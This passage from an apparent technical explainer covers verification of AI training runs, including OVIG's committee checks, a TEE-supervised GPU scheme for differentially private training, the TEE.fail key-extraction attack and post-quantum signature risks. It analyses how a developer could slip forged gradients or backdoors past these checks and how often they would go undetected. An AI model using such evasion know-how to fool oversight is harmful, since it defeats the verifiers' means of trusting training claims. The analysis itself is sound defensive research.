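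In tests of OVIG, the provider dropped one of ten parts of a batch, reused old gradients, calculated with fewer bits than declared, or altered the input data. OVIG detected all of these deviations in the intervals it checked. It also reduced the success rate of the attack on Qwen3-4B from 86 percent to zero. A check that compared the distance between weights instead let the attack succeed on every target when checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart. OVIG wrongly flagged at most 1.1 percent of honest intervals in any test.

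Verification added 14.3 percent to the computation in a modeled run of one million steps, with checkpoints every 2,000 steps and a five-member committee checking 5 percent of the intervals between checkpoints (25 of 500). The provider trained only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's roughly 4 billion weights, so the figure may not hold for full training. A provider who cheated in 50 intervals would have about a 7 percent chance of going undetected, but one who cheated in a single interval would have a 95 percent chance.

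To compensate, OVIG requires a deposit, about $493 in this example, that the provider loses if caught. This may discourage a contractor who wants to save on computing costs, but it would hardly matter to a government, or to a developer hiding a backdoor worth far more than any deposit.

Su and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted differences were set empirically and may stop working after large changes to the model, training method or hardware. Their system also depends on most of the committee being honest, gives the committee access to the data, and does not cover direct attacks on the optimizer's state. For a large pretraining run, a batch log could replace the fixed schedule, since the committee needs to know which batches to repeat only when it repeats them.

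### A trusted processor checking an untrusted GPU

Many GPUs in use have no TEE, but CPUs with one are common. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) use the CPU to supervise the GPU. They aim to prove that a developer trained with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one sample by shortening (clipping) each sample's gradient to a maximum length *C* and adding random noise to the average.

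The trusted processor keeps the official copy of the weights, the optimizer state and the random seeds. At each step, the GPU computes the clipped average gradient and commits to it. The processor then secretly decides at random whether to recompute the gradient itself. Either way, it adds the noise and updates the official weights. It sends the GPU only the seed for the noise, which the GPU can use to make the same update to its own copy. Training continues during recomputation, but the processor issues no certificate until every step selected for recomputation has passed.

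This design prevents most ways of bypassing the log. The GPU cannot change the official weights by swapping a checkpoint, because they never depend on its copy. The remaining way is to submit a forged gradient, such as one computed from the pirated novels instead of the logged articles. The processor rejects any gradient longer than *C*, which limits how much even an unchecked forgery can affect a single step.

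Ge and colleagues also had to account for rounding. If a recomputed gradient differs slightly from the GPU's, the processor accepts the difference but adds it to a running total. It stops the run when the total exceeds a limit, so an attacker can't exploit this tolerance indefinitely. If the difference is larger, the processor recomputes the gradient at higher precision before deciding whether to accept it.

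If 50 steps are false, checking 10 percent of all steps has a 99.5 percent chance of catching at least one. On language tasks, the system took 4.4 to 14.9 percent longer than ordinary private training on the GPU, while training entirely on the protected processor took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. The researchers used versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa and trained only small sets of added weights.

The threshold of 50 false steps is harder to justify for other purposes. Ge and colleagues chose it because, in their tests, up to 50 forged steps did little to help a developer recover the accuracy lost to privacy noise. A developer who wants to plant a backdoor might need fewer. Ten false steps would escape detection with a probability of 35 percent. Ge and colleagues also calculate that forgeries aimed at exposing one person's data could do far more damage to privacy than the attacks they tested.

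Scaling up would also be difficult. In these experiments, a 64-core processor took roughly 8.5 times as long as one GPU, so checking 10 percent of that GPU's steps used about 85 percent of the processor's capacity. With eight such GPUs, the processor could check only about 1.5 percent of their steps. Large models on faster GPUs would probably widen the gap. The approach therefore suits fine-tuning on older hardware better than training a frontier model.

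### Physical access and long-lived signatures

Designs that rely on attestation assume that the developer cannot obtain the hardware's signing keys. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses an inexpensive device placed between a server's processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. They recovered secret keys this way, including attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to withstand attacks that require physical access.

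That reply makes sense for a customer who rents machines in a guarded data center, but it is less reassuring when the developer under suspicion owns the machines. With a stolen key, the developer could sign quotes for an honest loader that never ran, and the certificates would still lead back to Intel until someone discovered the theft. Su and colleagues describe hardware attestation as an important but incomplete basis for trust. Ge and colleagues exclude side channels, such as timing, from their analysis.

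For a treaty or a serious legal dispute, the verifier should control physical access to the machines, such as with seals and cameras, or repeat randomly chosen training steps on its own hardware. Repeating steps would not reveal a stolen key, but a forged log would still have to describe steps that lead to the released weights. The developer would have to find such steps using only the committed data, with starting weights and a sample order that it could not choose.

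Signatures may have to remain convincing for many years, but Intel's hardware signs TDX quotes with ECDSA, which a large enough quantum computer could break. Post-quantum signature schemes are designed to resist such computers, but adopting one would not change the signatures on existing quotes.

If a signature scheme fails in 2030, anyone who can break it could forge a quote that appears to date from 2026, so a genuine quote would be weak evidence on its own. The developer can guard against this by recording each quote in a public log soon after the hardware signs it. As long as the hash function remained secure, a forger in 2030 could not add an entry to copies of the log that others had kept since 2026. Early recording would not help against someone who already knew of the weakness in 2026.

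New signature schemes carry risks too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production system. A cautious verifier could check each quote when it arrives and sign a dated confirmation with both an older scheme and a standardized post-quantum one, so that a forger would have to break both.
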